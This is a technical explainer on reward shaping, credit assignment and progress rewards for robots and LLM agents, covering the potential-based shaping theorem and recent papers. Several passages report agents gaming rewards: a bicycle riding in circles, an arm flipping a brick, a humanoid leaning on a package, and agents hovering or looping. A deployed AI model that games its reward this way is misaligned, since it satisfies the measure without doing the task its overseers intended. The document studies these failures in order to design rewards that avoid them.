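A robot might learn "go to the fridge" for a reward of 1 on arrival, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. It can stop right in front of the door after 8 steps, or slightly to one side after 12. It opens the door 30% of the time from the first position, because its body is in the way, and 90% of the time from the second. The subtask's return is 0.92 for the first position and 0.89 for the second, so the robot learns to stop in front of the door. If the reward on arrival were instead the chance of opening the door from where it stopped, the returns would be 0.28 and 0.80, and the robot would learn to stop to one side.

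Dietterich described the same fault in a simpler setting. A robot has to leave a room by either of two doors and reach a goal in the next room, with a reward of −1 for each move. The goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower one. A robot trained only to leave the room takes whichever door is nearer. If the lower door is one move closer, the robot's whole route is three moves longer than it would be through the upper door. Giving the upper exit a reward of −2 and the lower exit −6 fixes this, but someone has to know those values in advance. Dietterich concluded that in practice the programmer would have to supply them.

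HiPER gives the last action in a segment less credit if it ends in a bad state for the next subgoal, because the action's δ includes V_high, the learned value of that state. This works only once the value network has been trained on enough attempts to identify bad states.

Robot researchers encountered this problem in Habitat 2.0, a 2021 simulator of furnished homes. Its developers trained separate skills for navigating, picking, placing, opening and closing, and a planner ran them in sequence. Gu, Chaplot and colleagues (2022) report in *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement* that this worked better than training one policy for the whole task, but that the robot often stopped where its arm couldn't reach the object. The arm skills couldn't correct this error because they kept the base still.

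Long sequences make this worse. One of the benchmark's tasks is to bring a bowl from a closed drawer and a piece of fruit from a closed fridge to the table, which takes 15 skills in a row. If each skill succeeded 95% of the time from wherever the last one ended, the sequence would succeed in 46% of attempts.

Gu and colleagues let the base move during the arm skills, so a robot that had stopped too far away could come closer before reaching. They also rewarded the navigation skill for ending anywhere in a suitable region, whereas earlier work had required a single point. With these changes, average success on three long tasks was 63%, compared with 50% for the best alternative.

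Gu and colleagues warn that training a skill from every position in which the robot could arrive makes it harder to learn, since the skill can't succeed from some of those positions. They distinguish how many of its starting states a skill can handle from whether those states cover the places where the previous skill ends. Improving this coverage can easily make the skill worse at handling its starting states. Other researchers have trained an extra policy to connect two skills, or rewarded a skill for ending in states that resemble the next skill's starting states.

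Recent systems still have this trouble, such as the BEHAVIOR Challenge policies that reached a closed fridge with both hands full.

### Where a hierarchy adds little

Subgoals help least when a task has few of them. On ALFWorld's simplest tasks, which involve putting one object somewhere, the larger model Peng and colleagues tested reached 98.0% with PPO and 100% with HiPER. The figures were 75.0% and 95.5% on tasks with two objects, and 52.5% and 100% on tasks that involve cooling an object.

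Frequent rewards should also reduce the benefit of dividing an attempt into segments. If the agent gets a reliable reward right after each useful action, little credit has to be passed back over many steps, so the division helps little. This follows from the formulas, but neither HiPER nor HIPIF tested it, since both use a reward that comes mostly at the end.

A good method without subgoals can also do better than a hierarchical one. Diao and colleagues ran several methods on a three-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and VirtualHome, another household simulator:

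| Method | ALFWorld | VirtualHome | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO, without subgoals | 93.8% | 60.9% | 58.1% |
| HiPER | 88.3% | 45.5% | 42.6% |
| HIPIF, success reward only | 90.3% | 57.9% | 57.0% |
| HIPIF | 96.1% | 63.3% | 64.8% |
| HIPIF with GiGPO's advantages | 98.4% | 63.6% | 67.4% |

GiGPO beat HiPER on all three, the opposite of what Peng and colleagues found on ALFWorld. The set-ups differ in ways that could matter. For example, Peng and colleagues gave the model a list of the actions allowed at each turn, while Diao and colleagues gave it only general templates. GiGPO also slightly outperformed the version of HIPIF without penalties. The last row suggests that subgoals and better credit for single steps are partly separate improvements, and that a designer can use both.

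The study's own test of removing subgoals is less useful. On ALFWorld, the results for the three-billion-parameter model without subgoals exactly match those of PPO and a third method in all six task categories, probably because of a copying error.

Two-level methods also rely more on their value networks. When Peng and colleagues paired the small model with a value network a third of its size, overall success fell from 95.3% to 87.5%. On tasks with two objects, where dividing the credit should matter most, success fell from 91.3% to 39.3%.

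A hierarchy that a programmer fixes in advance can rule out the best way to do the task. Suppose the agent passes the fridge on its way to the apple. It could open the door then, so that it's already open when the agent comes back with the bread. But if the "put the apple away" subtask allows only actions on the apple and the microwave, the agent can't do this, however well it learns each subtask.

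## When does a progress reward change which behaviour is best?

A badly chosen progress reward can make some other behaviour earn more reward than doing the task. It doesn't rule out any way of doing the task, whereas a fixed hierarchy can rule out the best one.

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes a well-known case in which an agent was trained to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. When the agent got extra reward for riding towards the goal, it learned to ride in circles, because it earned the reward on part of each circle and was not penalised for riding away again.

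In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues had similar trouble with a simulated robot arm. The arm had 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds, to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. The agent learned nothing from a reward for stacking alone, so the researchers added rewards for parts of the task. In the final version, each step earned the agent up to 0.125 for having its fingers near the brick, 0.25 to 0.5 for holding the brick above the table, and 1 for having the bricks stacked.

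Earlier versions of the reward failed in three ways. One calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick, so the arm earned it by flipping the brick over. In another, the arm held the brick but never stacked it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. Sometimes the arm learned a grip that earned the grasping reward but was no use for stacking, which is another case of the hand-off problem.

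Stacking may still have been the best policy for the arm that wouldn't let go. With the final version's rewards, holding the brick for all 150 steps earns at most 75, while stacking it after 50 steps earns 100 from the stacking alone. If the earlier version had similar values, the agent was stuck in a habit it could leave only by briefly giving up some reward. The circling bicycle shows a different fault, where a reward that an agent can collect repeatedly may be worth more than reaching the goal. Mathematics can rule out this second fault, but it can't guarantee that an agent will find the best policy.

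### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its *potential*. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, add this to the task's own reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Whatever the potential is, the policy with the highest expected return stays the same.

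In the kitchen, Φ could be the share of goal predicates that hold. Suppose the apple is in the microwave and γ is 0.99. Putting the bread in the fridge raises Φ from 1/3 to 2/3, so the agent receives 0.99 × 0.667 − 0.333 = +0.327. If it takes the bread out again, it receives 0.99 × 0.333 − 0.667 = −0.337.

The proof adds up the extra rewards of a whole attempt, from the first state s₀ to the last state s_T, with the usual discounting:

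[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The terms for every other intermediate state cancel in the same way, leaving only those for the first and last states. If the potential of the last state is zero, the total is −Φ(s₀). The agent can't influence this total, because it depends only on where the attempt began. Every policy's return from that starting state therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of the policies stays the same.

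The argument also works from any later state. The expected return of each action in state s becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for all the actions available there, subtracting it doesn't change which action is best.

Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give a simple test, which is that without discounting, the extra rewards around any loop of states must add up to zero. The bicycle's reward fails this test. With discounting, putting the bread in and taking it straight out gives a total extra reward of 0.327 − 0.99 × 0.337 = −0.007. Standing still for two steps with one predicate met gives exactly the same total, so the agent gains nothing by looping.

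*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse, that any other kind of extra reward for moving between states makes a worse policy look best in some task. Such a reward may still be safe in a particular task, but the designer has to check that task.

### How an attempt ends

The proof needs the last state to have zero potential, even if the agent has done most of the work by then. Suppose a designer ignores this and lets the kitchen keep its potential at the end. At step 140 both foods are in place, and the agent can either declare itself done or try to turn on the microwave. Measured from that moment, and leaving out the −Φ(s) that all the options share, it can expect:

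- 0.99 × 0.67 = 0.66 if it gives up on the next step
- 0.99²⁰ × (1 + 1) = 1.64 if it turns the microwave on 20 steps later, from the success reward and the final potential
- 0.99¹¹⁰ × 0.67 = 0.22 if it tries and runs out of time

Giving up is then the better choice unless the agent has at least a 31% chance of success. Under the success-only reward, giving up gives no reward, so trying is better whenever the agent has any chance of success. Setting the final potential to zero restores this preference for trying, because the agent then loses 0.67 on its last step, however the attempt ends.

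Time limits make this harder to get right. If the limit is a real part of the task, the attempt ends at step 250 and the progress reward is taken back. If the agent can't observe the time, the same kitchen state sometimes leads to a sudden loss of 0.67 and sometimes doesn't, which makes it harder to train the value network. Adding the remaining time to the network's input solves this.

Often the limit exists only because researchers have to stop each attempt somewhere. Training programs then commonly use the value network's prediction for the last state in place of the rewards the agent would have gone on to earn. They should not also deduct the last state's potential, because a network trained on shaped rewards already predicts a return that is lower than the unshaped return by Φ(s_T). If a program instead treats the cut-off as a true ending but omits the deduction, the agent keeps a bonus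 of γᵀΦ(s_T) for unfinished work.

*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the theorem to train real robot arms, with a learned progress score as the potential. Its proof lets the number of steps go to infinity, so the leftover term vanishes. With γ = 0.99, however, that term is still 22% of the final progress after 150 steps.

### Credit that the agent pays back

In the attempt where the agent puts the apple away at step 60 and the bread at step 140 but never turns on the microwave, potential-based shaping pays:

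- +0.33 at step 60
- −0.003 at each step while one predicate holds
- +0.33 at step 140
- −0.007 at each step while two hold
- −0.67 when the attempt ends

With discounting, these add up to exactly zero, the same as for an agent that spends 250 steps facing a wall. This shaping gives credit when progress happens and takes it back later, so it gives unfinished work no lasting value. It suits partial credit that is meant to guide the agent, but not partial credit that is meant to reflect what unfinished work is worth.

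Since the total never changes, it may seem odd that shaping helps at all. With a perfectly accurate value function, it wouldn't. Shaping lowers both Q(s, a) and V(s) by Φ(s), so the advantage Q − V of every action stays as it was. The benefit comes earlier, while the value network still predicts zero everywhere and, without shaping, every δ is zero. With shaping, the same network gives

δ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

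which is the δ that an unshaped agent would get if its value network had started out predicting Φ. The potential therefore acts as a first guess at the value function, and a useful potential is one that resembles the true values.

In GRPO, which has no value network, correct shaping adds the same −Φ(s₀) to the total reward of every attempt in a group. If GRPO uses only these totals, the advantages don't change, and the agent still learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails.

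The theorem also doesn't help in choosing a potential. The share of satisfied predicates is a poor measure of progress in some kitchen states. For example, an agent that starts the empty microwave gets +0.33 for a step it will have to undo. It loses this bonus when it undoes the step, so the best policy doesn't change, but the bonus still encourages the wrong action early in training.

A potential based on the remaining work avoids this. In *Learning with Expert Abstractions for Efficient Multi-Task Continuous Control* (Jewett and Saisubramanian, 2025), an expert supplies a simplified model of the task, such as a floor plan divided into squares with a key, a door and some objects on it. A planner finds the route to the goal that takes the least work in this model, and the potential is minus the work remaining on that route. It rises when the agent fetches the key or carries an object towards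 its destination, and it reaches zero at the goal. If a microwave were already running empty, such a planner would include the step of switching it off, so starting it early would earn nothing.

Even a very inaccurate model leaves the best policy unchanged, but it may not speed up learning. Jewett and Saisubramanian tested a floor plan divided into squares and a coarser one divided into rooms. The plan with squares worked well in every task, while the plan with rooms was enough for a task with a key and a locked door but led to poor results in two single-room mazes, where the potential hardly ever changed.

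### Five ways to pay for progress

The potential form is one of several ways to turn the same progress into reward. To compare them, take the kitchen at step 140 again. The apple is in the microwave, and the agent stands at the open fridge with the bread in its gripper. It puts the bread in, and then does one of four things:

- *Finishes:* turns the microwave on 20 steps later, which ends the attempt
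- *Loops:* takes the bread out and puts it back in, over and over, until step 250
- *Hovers:* does nothing more until step 250
- *Undoes:* takes the bread out after 10 steps and does nothing more

The table gives the return from step 140 with γ = 0.99. In every row, success earns 1 in addition to the extra reward.

| Extra reward | Finishes | Loops | Hovers | Undoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
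| 1/3 every time a predicate becomes true | 1.42 | **11.3** | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1/3 only the first time each predicate becomes true | 1.42 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Share of predicates that hold at the end | 1.64 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Progress score at every step | 13.8 | 33.7 | **44.8** | 25.6 |
| Potential form, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | 0.48 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

The repeatable bonus recreates the bicycle problem. With no time limit, a bonus of 1 every second step is worth 1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50. Here the bonus is only a third of 1 and there is a time limit, but looping still earns eight times as much as finishing. A larger success reward would help, but it would have to exceed 13 in this example, and a longer time limit would raise that threshold.

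Rewarding the agent with its current score at every step makes hovering best because, as the first section explains, finishing stops the rewards. The agent in this row doesn't have to be close to finishing, since undoing the work also yields more reward than completing it.

Finishing the task earns the most reward under both the first-time bonus and the score at the end. But both rules give unfinished work a lasting value, so neither is safe in the theorem's sense. When finishing is uncertain, they can favour policy X, which never turns on the microwave, over one that sometimes completes the task. The first-time bonus also gives the same reward whether the agent leaves the bread in the fridge or takes it out again. To predict this bonus, a value network needs information about which bonuses the agent has already collected, which the state of the kitchen may not show.

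Every number in the last row is 0.33 lower than in the first row because Φ was 1/3 when the comparison began. Only the timing of the rewards within each attempt differs.

### Does paying for each increase reward stagnation?

Many systems use a simpler formula than the potential form and pay the plain increase in progress, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Tan and colleagues argue that this creates a "semantic trap", in which the agent learns to reach a state with high progress and stay there. They rearrange the discounted total for an attempt of T steps:

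G = −Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + … + γᵀ⁻²Φ(s_T₋₁)] + γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T)

As T goes to infinity, the last term vanishes, leaving the fixed −Φ(s₀) and a weighted sum of the progress at every step. Tan and colleagues conclude that the agent does best by holding a high score instead of completing the task.

The algebra is correct, but it doesn't support the conclusion. If attempts end when the task is complete, the last term can't be dropped, because it contains the credit for the final state. If attempts never end, a completed task keeps a score of 1 at every later step, which is more than any unfinished one. An agent that hovers at 0.9 gets no further reward, whereas finishing gives it another 0.1. The description of the trap fits the rule that gives the whole score as reward at every step, under which hovering is best.

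Rewarding plain increases does distort the task in another way, by favouring early progress. Suppose one action takes the agent straight to a progress score of 0.9 but leaves it unable to finish. Another route completes the task at step 20, with no measured progress until then. With a discount factor of 0.99, the dead end has a return of 0.9, which is higher than the 0.99¹⁹ = 0.826 for completing the task.

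A progress reward changes which behaviour is best only under fairly special conditions. If progress on the longer route rose evenly, by 0.05 per step, completing the task would earn 0.91, slightly more than the dead end. If the agent also gets the task's own reward of 1, completion earns 0.826 + 0.826 = 1.65 even in the first case. The dead end then earns more only if the designer gives the progress reward more than 11 times the weight of the success reward.

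The agent can also keep some credit for work that it undoes, because discounting shrinks the later loss. If it puts the bread away and takes it out 100 steps later, it keeps 0.33 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) = 0.21. This rule still doesn't make looping the best behaviour, since looping as fast as possible is worth about 0.17 in total, compared with 0.33 for putting the bread away and leaving it there.

Tan and colleagues saw agents stagnate when they removed the potential form on three real-robot tasks. Average success fell from 85.0% to 41.3%, and the agents settled in states that were nearly good enough. If the change also removed the separate completion reward, a preference for quick partial progress could explain part of the drop. If the completion reward stayed in place, something else was probably the cause, perhaps errors in the learned score or the difficulty of the last few millimetres. The experiment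 is good evidence for using the potential form with their system, but weaker evidence for their explanation.

### Changing the starting states

Designers can avoid distorting the reward by leaving it unchanged and making success easier to reach. Popov and colleagues started attempts partway through the task. When they took starting states from anywhere along a trained controller's successful runs, the agents needed only the reward for stacking. All ten learned to stack reliably within a million steps, less than an hour of practice on 16 simulated robots.

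Starting only some attempts with the brick already in the gripper improved results with the partial rewards, but did not make the success-only reward work. The finer spacing between starting states seems to matter because an agent that starts just before the end of the task soon succeeds, and can then learn from slightly earlier states.

In the kitchen task, some attempts would start with both foods in place, some with the agent at the fridge, and so on. Because this adds no extra reward, the agent has none to collect by repeating a step. But someone has to supply the successful runs, or at least suitable states from them, and the researchers must be able to put the room into those states. A simulator can restore a saved scene instantly, while in a real kitchen a person would have to put the bread back.

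### Fading the progress reward

Another approach is to pay for progress early in training and then stop. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AtomicRL*, use it for vision-language-action models that carry out long tasks with a robot arm. A small network estimates progress within each subtask, and the reward is

r = r_task + α × r_progress

where α falls in a straight line as training goes on. Zhang and colleagues argue that a lasting progress reward can drown out the success reward and draw the policy towards local gains.

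Once α reaches zero, the agent is rewarded only for success, so the best policy is the intended one. Before then, α may need to be very small for the intended policy to be best. If the progress reward were the kitchen score given at every step, as in the table, hovering would earn more than finishing until α fell below about 0.026. An agent that had spent most of its training learning to hover might never have completed the task by the time the reward changed, and would then have no successes to learn from. Fading therefore works best with a progress reward that was nearly safe to begin with.

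Zhang and colleagues tested several rewards on LIBERO's ten long tasks, starting from a deliberately weak policy. They trained it with PPO and with their own credit rule, SAPO:

| Extra reward | PPO | SAPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 87.8% |
| For each subtask | 80.2% | 89.4% |
| For progress, constant | 81.8% | 89.0% |
| For progress, fading | not run | 89.6% |

Fading the reward gained 0.6 points over keeping it constant. With 50 trials on each of ten tasks, the standard error of each figure is over a point, so the difference is too small to show whether fading helped. The results do suggest that the constant progress reward did no great harm in this case.

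Changing the credit rule made a much larger difference. Like PPO, SAPO adds up later δs, but it gives less weight to δs from a failed subtask when passing them back to earlier subtasks. If the agent puts the apple away and then drops the bread, the drop counts less against the actions that put the apple away. HiPER passes no δs back across the boundary between two subgoals.

This filter can distort credit too, even though it doesn't change the reward. SAPO passes back positive δ values from the next subtask in full and negative ones only in part. Suppose the next subtask gives a δ of +0.5 half of the time and −0.5 otherwise. The average is zero, but if SAPO halves the negative values, the earlier action gets an average credit of +0.125. An action that often leaves the robot badly placed for the next subtask would therefore get too much credit. The results suggest that this harm is small compared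 with the filter's benefit, at least on these tasks. The full AtomicRL method, which includes extra practice on weak subtasks, completed five tasks in a row 80.1% of the time on CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, compared with 70.6% for PPO.

### Paying for progress only until success

A schedule based on time does not depend on whether the agent has learned anything. *LAGEA* (Chowdhury, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) instead ties the extra reward to failure. After each attempt, a vision-language model writes a short structured report on what went wrong. The system then rewards the arm for moving towards states that match the goal and the report.

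The task reward is −1 at a step where the task is unfinished and +1 at a successful one. The agent gets the extra reward only at unfinished steps, and its weight ρ shrinks as the agent improves:

ρ = ρ_min + (ρ_max − ρ_min)(1 − P)

P is an estimate of competence between 0 and 1. It is the larger of the recent success rate and the square of the share of steps that moved towards the goal. Because of the second term, P can be high even if the arm never completes the task. If 90% of steps bring the arm closer, P is at least 0.81 and the guidance nearly disappears.

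Chowdhury and colleagues start from the potential form but pass it through a function that limits its size:

r_goal = tanh((γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)) / τ)

The telescoping proof no longer applies, because tanh shrinks large changes more than small ones. With τ = 0.1 and no discounting, ten steps that each raise the potential by 0.05 earn 0.46 each, or 4.6 in total. One step that lowers the potential by 0.5 subtracts only 1.0. The arm is then back where it started with a net reward of 3.6, so it could increase its total reward by approaching slowly and retreating fast.

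The size limit makes up for this. The extra reward lies between −1 and 1 and its weight is always below 1, so an unfinished step can never earn more than zero in total. A successful step earns +1, so the arm always does better by finishing than by looping. The extra reward can still affect how it finishes. With ρ = 0.5, ten steps with an extra reward of 0.8 each earn −6 in total, while eight steps with no extra reward earn −8, so the slower route scores higher.

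LAGEA beat the best earlier methods by 9.0% on simulated arm tasks with random goals, 5.3% with fixed goals, and 17% on a second set of tasks. These gains come from the whole system, including the written reports, so they don't show how much the failure-only rule contributes.

### Keeping the final progress as value

The approaches so far treat lasting credit for unfinished work as a side effect to remove, but *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps it on purpose. Its agents are language models that operate apps instead of robots. A typical request is to move a wake-up alarm earlier and switch off two others, and the environment can check each part separately, much like the kitchen predicates.

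After every turn, ProCredit reruns the checks and pays c times the change in the share that pass, with c = 0.5 and no discounting. It counts only checks that fail at the start, so an idle agent gets no free credit. The total for an attempt is

S = R + c(Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀))

where R is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. This is the telescoped sum for γ = 1 without the payback at the end. Ma and colleagues point out that with the payback, a group of failed attempts would again have identical scores. Without it, 54.9% of such groups contained usable differences when they trained their smallest model.

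Without the payback, the theorem's general guarantee no longer holds, but two weaker ones do. A successful attempt always scores at least 1 more than a failed attempt at the same task, because it receives R and has at least as much progress. If some policy can complete the task every time, the policies with the highest expected score are exactly those that do so.

When no policy is that reliable, c sets how much partial completion counts relative to success in the score. In the kitchen, policy X scores 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.33. Policy Y, which finishes 60% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing, scores 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.90. A policy like Y needs to finish only 22% of the time to beat X, compared with 29% under ERA's rewards and about 68% under EmboMatrix's.

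The progress reward can still favour a policy that succeeds less often. Suppose a third policy finishes 55% of the time and puts both foods away in the other attempts. Its score is 0.55 × 1.5 + 0.45 × 0.33 = 0.98, which is higher than Y's. Many owners would agree with that choice, but a designer who cares only about full success would not, and could reduce c. The question doesn't arise in Ma and colleagues' training tasks, because the apps behave predictably and every task has a known solution, whereas a robot that sometimes drops the bread has no policy that always succeeds.

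ProCredit also uses the progress rewards to divide credit within an attempt. It sums two advantages. One compares the attempt's total reward with the totals of others in its group, as GRPO does. The other compares the reward from each turn onward with the average over all turns in the group. In the twelve-turn kitchen attempt from the comparison of EmboMatrix and ERA, the reward from each turn onward is 0.33 at turns 1 to 5, 0.17 at turns 6 to 11, and 0 at turn 12, where the agent stops with the microwave off. The premature stop therefore gets the least credit. The failed try at putting the bread in the closed fridge gets as much credit as the successful one, because both turns have the same reward from that point onward.

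Ma and colleagues compared ProCredit with ordinary GRPO and with a version that only added final progress to each attempt's total. The table shows the share of test tasks completed in AppWorld, an environment of simulated apps, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with final progress | ProCredit | ProCredit, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 66.3% | 65.4% | 71.5% | 68.5% |
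| 9 billion | 72.8% | 74.8% | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| 35 billion | 75.0% | 76.4% | 78.7% | 65.1% |

Rewarding final progress alone had little effect. Most of the gain came from crediting progress to the turns that led to it. Rewarding lasting progress and assigning credit within an attempt are therefore distinct choices with different effects.

The last column shows the preference for early progress from the semantic-trap example in trained agents. With γ = 0.95, each additional turn reduces the credit earlier turns receive for later rewards by 5%, even if the turn was necessary. When every attempt in a group succeeded, the shortest one nearly always got the most credit. The two smaller models learned to use fewer turns, which hardly affected their success on easy tasks but lowered it on tasks that needed more steps.

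## How can progress be scored without access to the simulator's state?

In the simulated kitchen, a program can look up whether the bread is in the fridge. A real robot has only camera images and readings from its own joints. The joint readings give the gripper's position and how far it has closed, but nothing about the bread once the robot lets go of it. The camera can't show the bread either once the fridge door shuts. A real robot therefore needs a substitute for any reward that uses a predicate or a distance, including the success reward.

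Researchers have tried having a language model write the reward as a program, training a network to recognise the current stage of the task, and training a general model to compare images from before and after an action.

### Reward code from a list of subtasks

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, describe RDA, a system in which GPT-5 writes and revises the reward. It needs an instruction and a simulated environment, but no demonstrations or labels. GPT-5 splits the instruction into subtasks and writes several candidate rewards, each a weighted sum with one term per subtask:

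r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_J r_J

RDA then repeats three steps:

1. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on each candidate reward.
2. GPT-5 watches videos of each policy, scores every subtask from 0 to 1 and explains the score.
3. RDA keeps the candidate with the highest average score, and GPT-5 revises the subtasks and the code to fix the faults it found.

In one task, a simulated humanoid has to push a package to a target. An early policy succeeded every time, but it did so by leaning on the package with its torso, a problem the success rate did not reveal. GPT-5 scored the hand-contact subtask 0.5 and changed the code so that the reward for moving the package depended on the hand with the weaker contact. Over the later rounds, a rating of how well the policy's behaviour matched the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68.

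On twelve tabletop tasks, RDA's policies reached 90% success, compared with 74% for dense rewards written by people and 17% for success-only rewards. Eureka, an earlier method whose language model receives reward statistics but no video, reached 87%. On four humanoid tasks, RDA's success rate of 42% was slightly below Eureka's, but its policies' behaviour matched the instructions better (0.70 against 0.47). Another language model, GPT-4.1, rated this match from video, so it may overlook some of the same things as GPT-5.

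RDA still needs the simulator's state. GPT-5 judges behaviour from video, but the reward code it writes reads exact positions and contacts from the simulator. A policy could learn in simulation and then move to a real robot, as Yu and colleagues' policies did, but it couldn't keep learning there from the same reward. The search also takes a lot of computation, with twenty training runs for each tabletop task. The reward terms can also conflict. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from throwing it, a failure similar to that of the arm that held its brick and never stacked it.

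*Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the simulator's record with points tracked in camera images. The system locates the gripper, the object and the target at the start of an attempt, then follows points on each in three dimensions. A language model writes a function that turns these positions into a potential, and a numerical search fits the function's thresholds and weights to five demonstrations. Because the function works on relative positions, Xu and colleagues could reuse it with new objects, layouts and camera angles without retraining. In the kitchen, it could reward the robot for moving the loaf closer to the fridge shelf, although the tracker would presumably lose the loaf once the door closed.

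### Recognising the stage, then measuring progress within it

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, learn a reward from 30 successful demonstrations of each task. In their method, STDR, a vision-language model divides each demonstration video into stages such as approaching, grasping and moving. These stages provide the labels for training two networks. The first predicts the current stage from a short run of recent images. The second takes the current image and the predicted stage, and estimates how much of that stage is done. Its training label is the fraction of the stage's time that has passed.

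If there are K stages, numbered from 0, the agent is in stage k, and p is its progress within that stage, the reward at each unfinished step is

R = (k + p) / K

A successful step earns 1. The kitchen task might have five stages: pick up the apple, put it in the microwave, pick up the bread, put it in the fridge, and switch the microwave on. Halfway through the fourth stage, with three stages complete, the reward is (3 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.70.

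The demonstrations all succeed, whereas an untrained agent soon reaches situations that none of them contain. STDR uses another network to detect unfamiliar images and sets the stage back to 0 when they appear. For tasks that involve grasping, a separate network must also confirm a stable grasp before the stage can advance. When Yang and colleagues removed this check, agents often moved towards the target with an empty gripper.

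Yang and colleagues trained policies from scratch on 14 simulated tasks, with four runs each. STDR beat VIP and LIV, two rewards that measure how closely the current image resembles a goal, on every task. On three tasks in Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen with a robot arm, it also beat a hand-written reward that used the simulator's state. But Yang and colleagues wrote that reward themselves, since no official one exists, and a better one might have won. The comparison is more informative on three tasks in ManiSkill, which supplies its own:

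| Reward | Pull a cube | Push a cube | Pick up a cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| LIV | 5.1% | 3.4% | 0% |
| STDR | 95.9% | 94.3% | 63.2% |
| Hand-written, using simulator state | 95.5% | 93.1% | 96.1% |

STDR matched the hand-written reward when the arm only had to pull or push the cube, but did much worse when the arm had to grasp it. The gripper takes up little of the image, so a good grasp and a near miss look similar.

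These results still depended on the simulator to detect success. Yang and colleagues didn't train a policy on a real arm; they only scored recorded videos. They also note that STDR suits tasks whose stages always come in the same order. In the kitchen, an agent could just as well put the bread away first, and a stage network trained on demonstrations that start with the apple might then give it credit for an apple it hasn't touched.

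STDR gives the whole score at every step. The same rule made hovering the best strategy in the kitchen, so STDR carries the same risk if success ends the attempt.

### Comparing two moments

STDR needs new demonstrations and new training for each task. Tan and colleagues train one general model, which estimates how much progress a robot made between two moments. Its inputs are the instruction and images of the starting state, the goal, the moment before and the moment after, from several cameras. Its output is a number they call a *hop*. If Φ is progress from 0 to 1, the label for a hop is

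- (Φ_after − Φ_before) / (1 − Φ_before) if progress rose
- (Φ_after − Φ_before) / Φ_before if progress fell

A positive hop is the share of the remaining work that the robot completed, and a negative hop is the share of its earlier progress that it lost. Going from 0.4 to 0.7 is a hop of 0.3 / 0.6 = +0.5, and falling back to 0.4 is a hop of −0.3 / 0.7 = −0.43. Chaining predicted hops always keeps the progress estimate between 0 and 1, whereas adding up predicted plain differences could push it outside that range.

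To make the labels, people mark the key moments in each demonstration. A program then picks the same number of frames from each section between those moments and numbers the chosen frames evenly from 0 to 1. Pairs of frames in reverse order provide the negative hops. The training set has 35 million samples from about 3,400 hours of video of real robots, simulations and people doing tasks by hand. Adapting the model to a new task takes one more demonstration.

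Small errors in the hops would build up over a long attempt, so the system also estimates progress by comparing the current image with the start and with the goal, then averages the three estimates. For example, estimates of 0.70, 0.64 and 0.66 give 0.67. On three real-robot tasks, the full method had a success rate of 85.0%, compared with 62.5% to 70.0% when it used only one of the three estimates and 63.2% without the extra demonstration.

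The reward takes the potential form:

r = r_success + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here r_success is 1 when the estimated progress reaches 0.95, and 0 otherwise. This lets the robot practise without a person watching for success, but the same model determines both the shaping reward and r_success. The shaping theorem ensures that the shaping reward doesn't change which policy is best for r_success. However, if the model gives a half-inserted plug a score of 0.96, the robot is still rewarded as if it had succeeded.

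| Method | Simulation: success | Simulation: attempts | Real robot: success | Real robot: attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of 50 demonstrations | 31.5% | – | 9.8% | – |
| Reinforcement learning, success only | 79.9% | 560 | 68.0% | 183 |
| Reinforcement learning, learned progress | 81.0% | 395 | 95.2% | 150 |

Tan and colleagues report that the robot went from almost no successes to 95% in about 150 attempts, or roughly an hour of practice. However, the table lists the number of attempts needed to reach 80% of the final success rate, so reaching 95% may have taken longer.

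In simulation, the progress reward made learning faster but hardly changed the final result. The real-robot gain was much larger, but the success-only comparison there used a different training method, ConRFT, so the reward may not account for all of the gain.

### Elapsed time as a label

Elapsed time is the easiest progress label to get because every video includes it, but it can be badly wrong even when the demonstration succeeds. For example, one robot might have the apple in the microwave at step 60 and finish the kitchen task at step 160. Another might have to search for the apple, put it in at step 120 and finish at step 220. Dividing elapsed steps by total steps gives the same kitchen state a label of 0.38 in the first video and 0.55 in the second.

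Using equal time slices of each demonstration as stages has the same fault. One team in the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge compared such slices with the tasks' real steps and found that, on average, only half of the frames in a slice belonged to its most common step.

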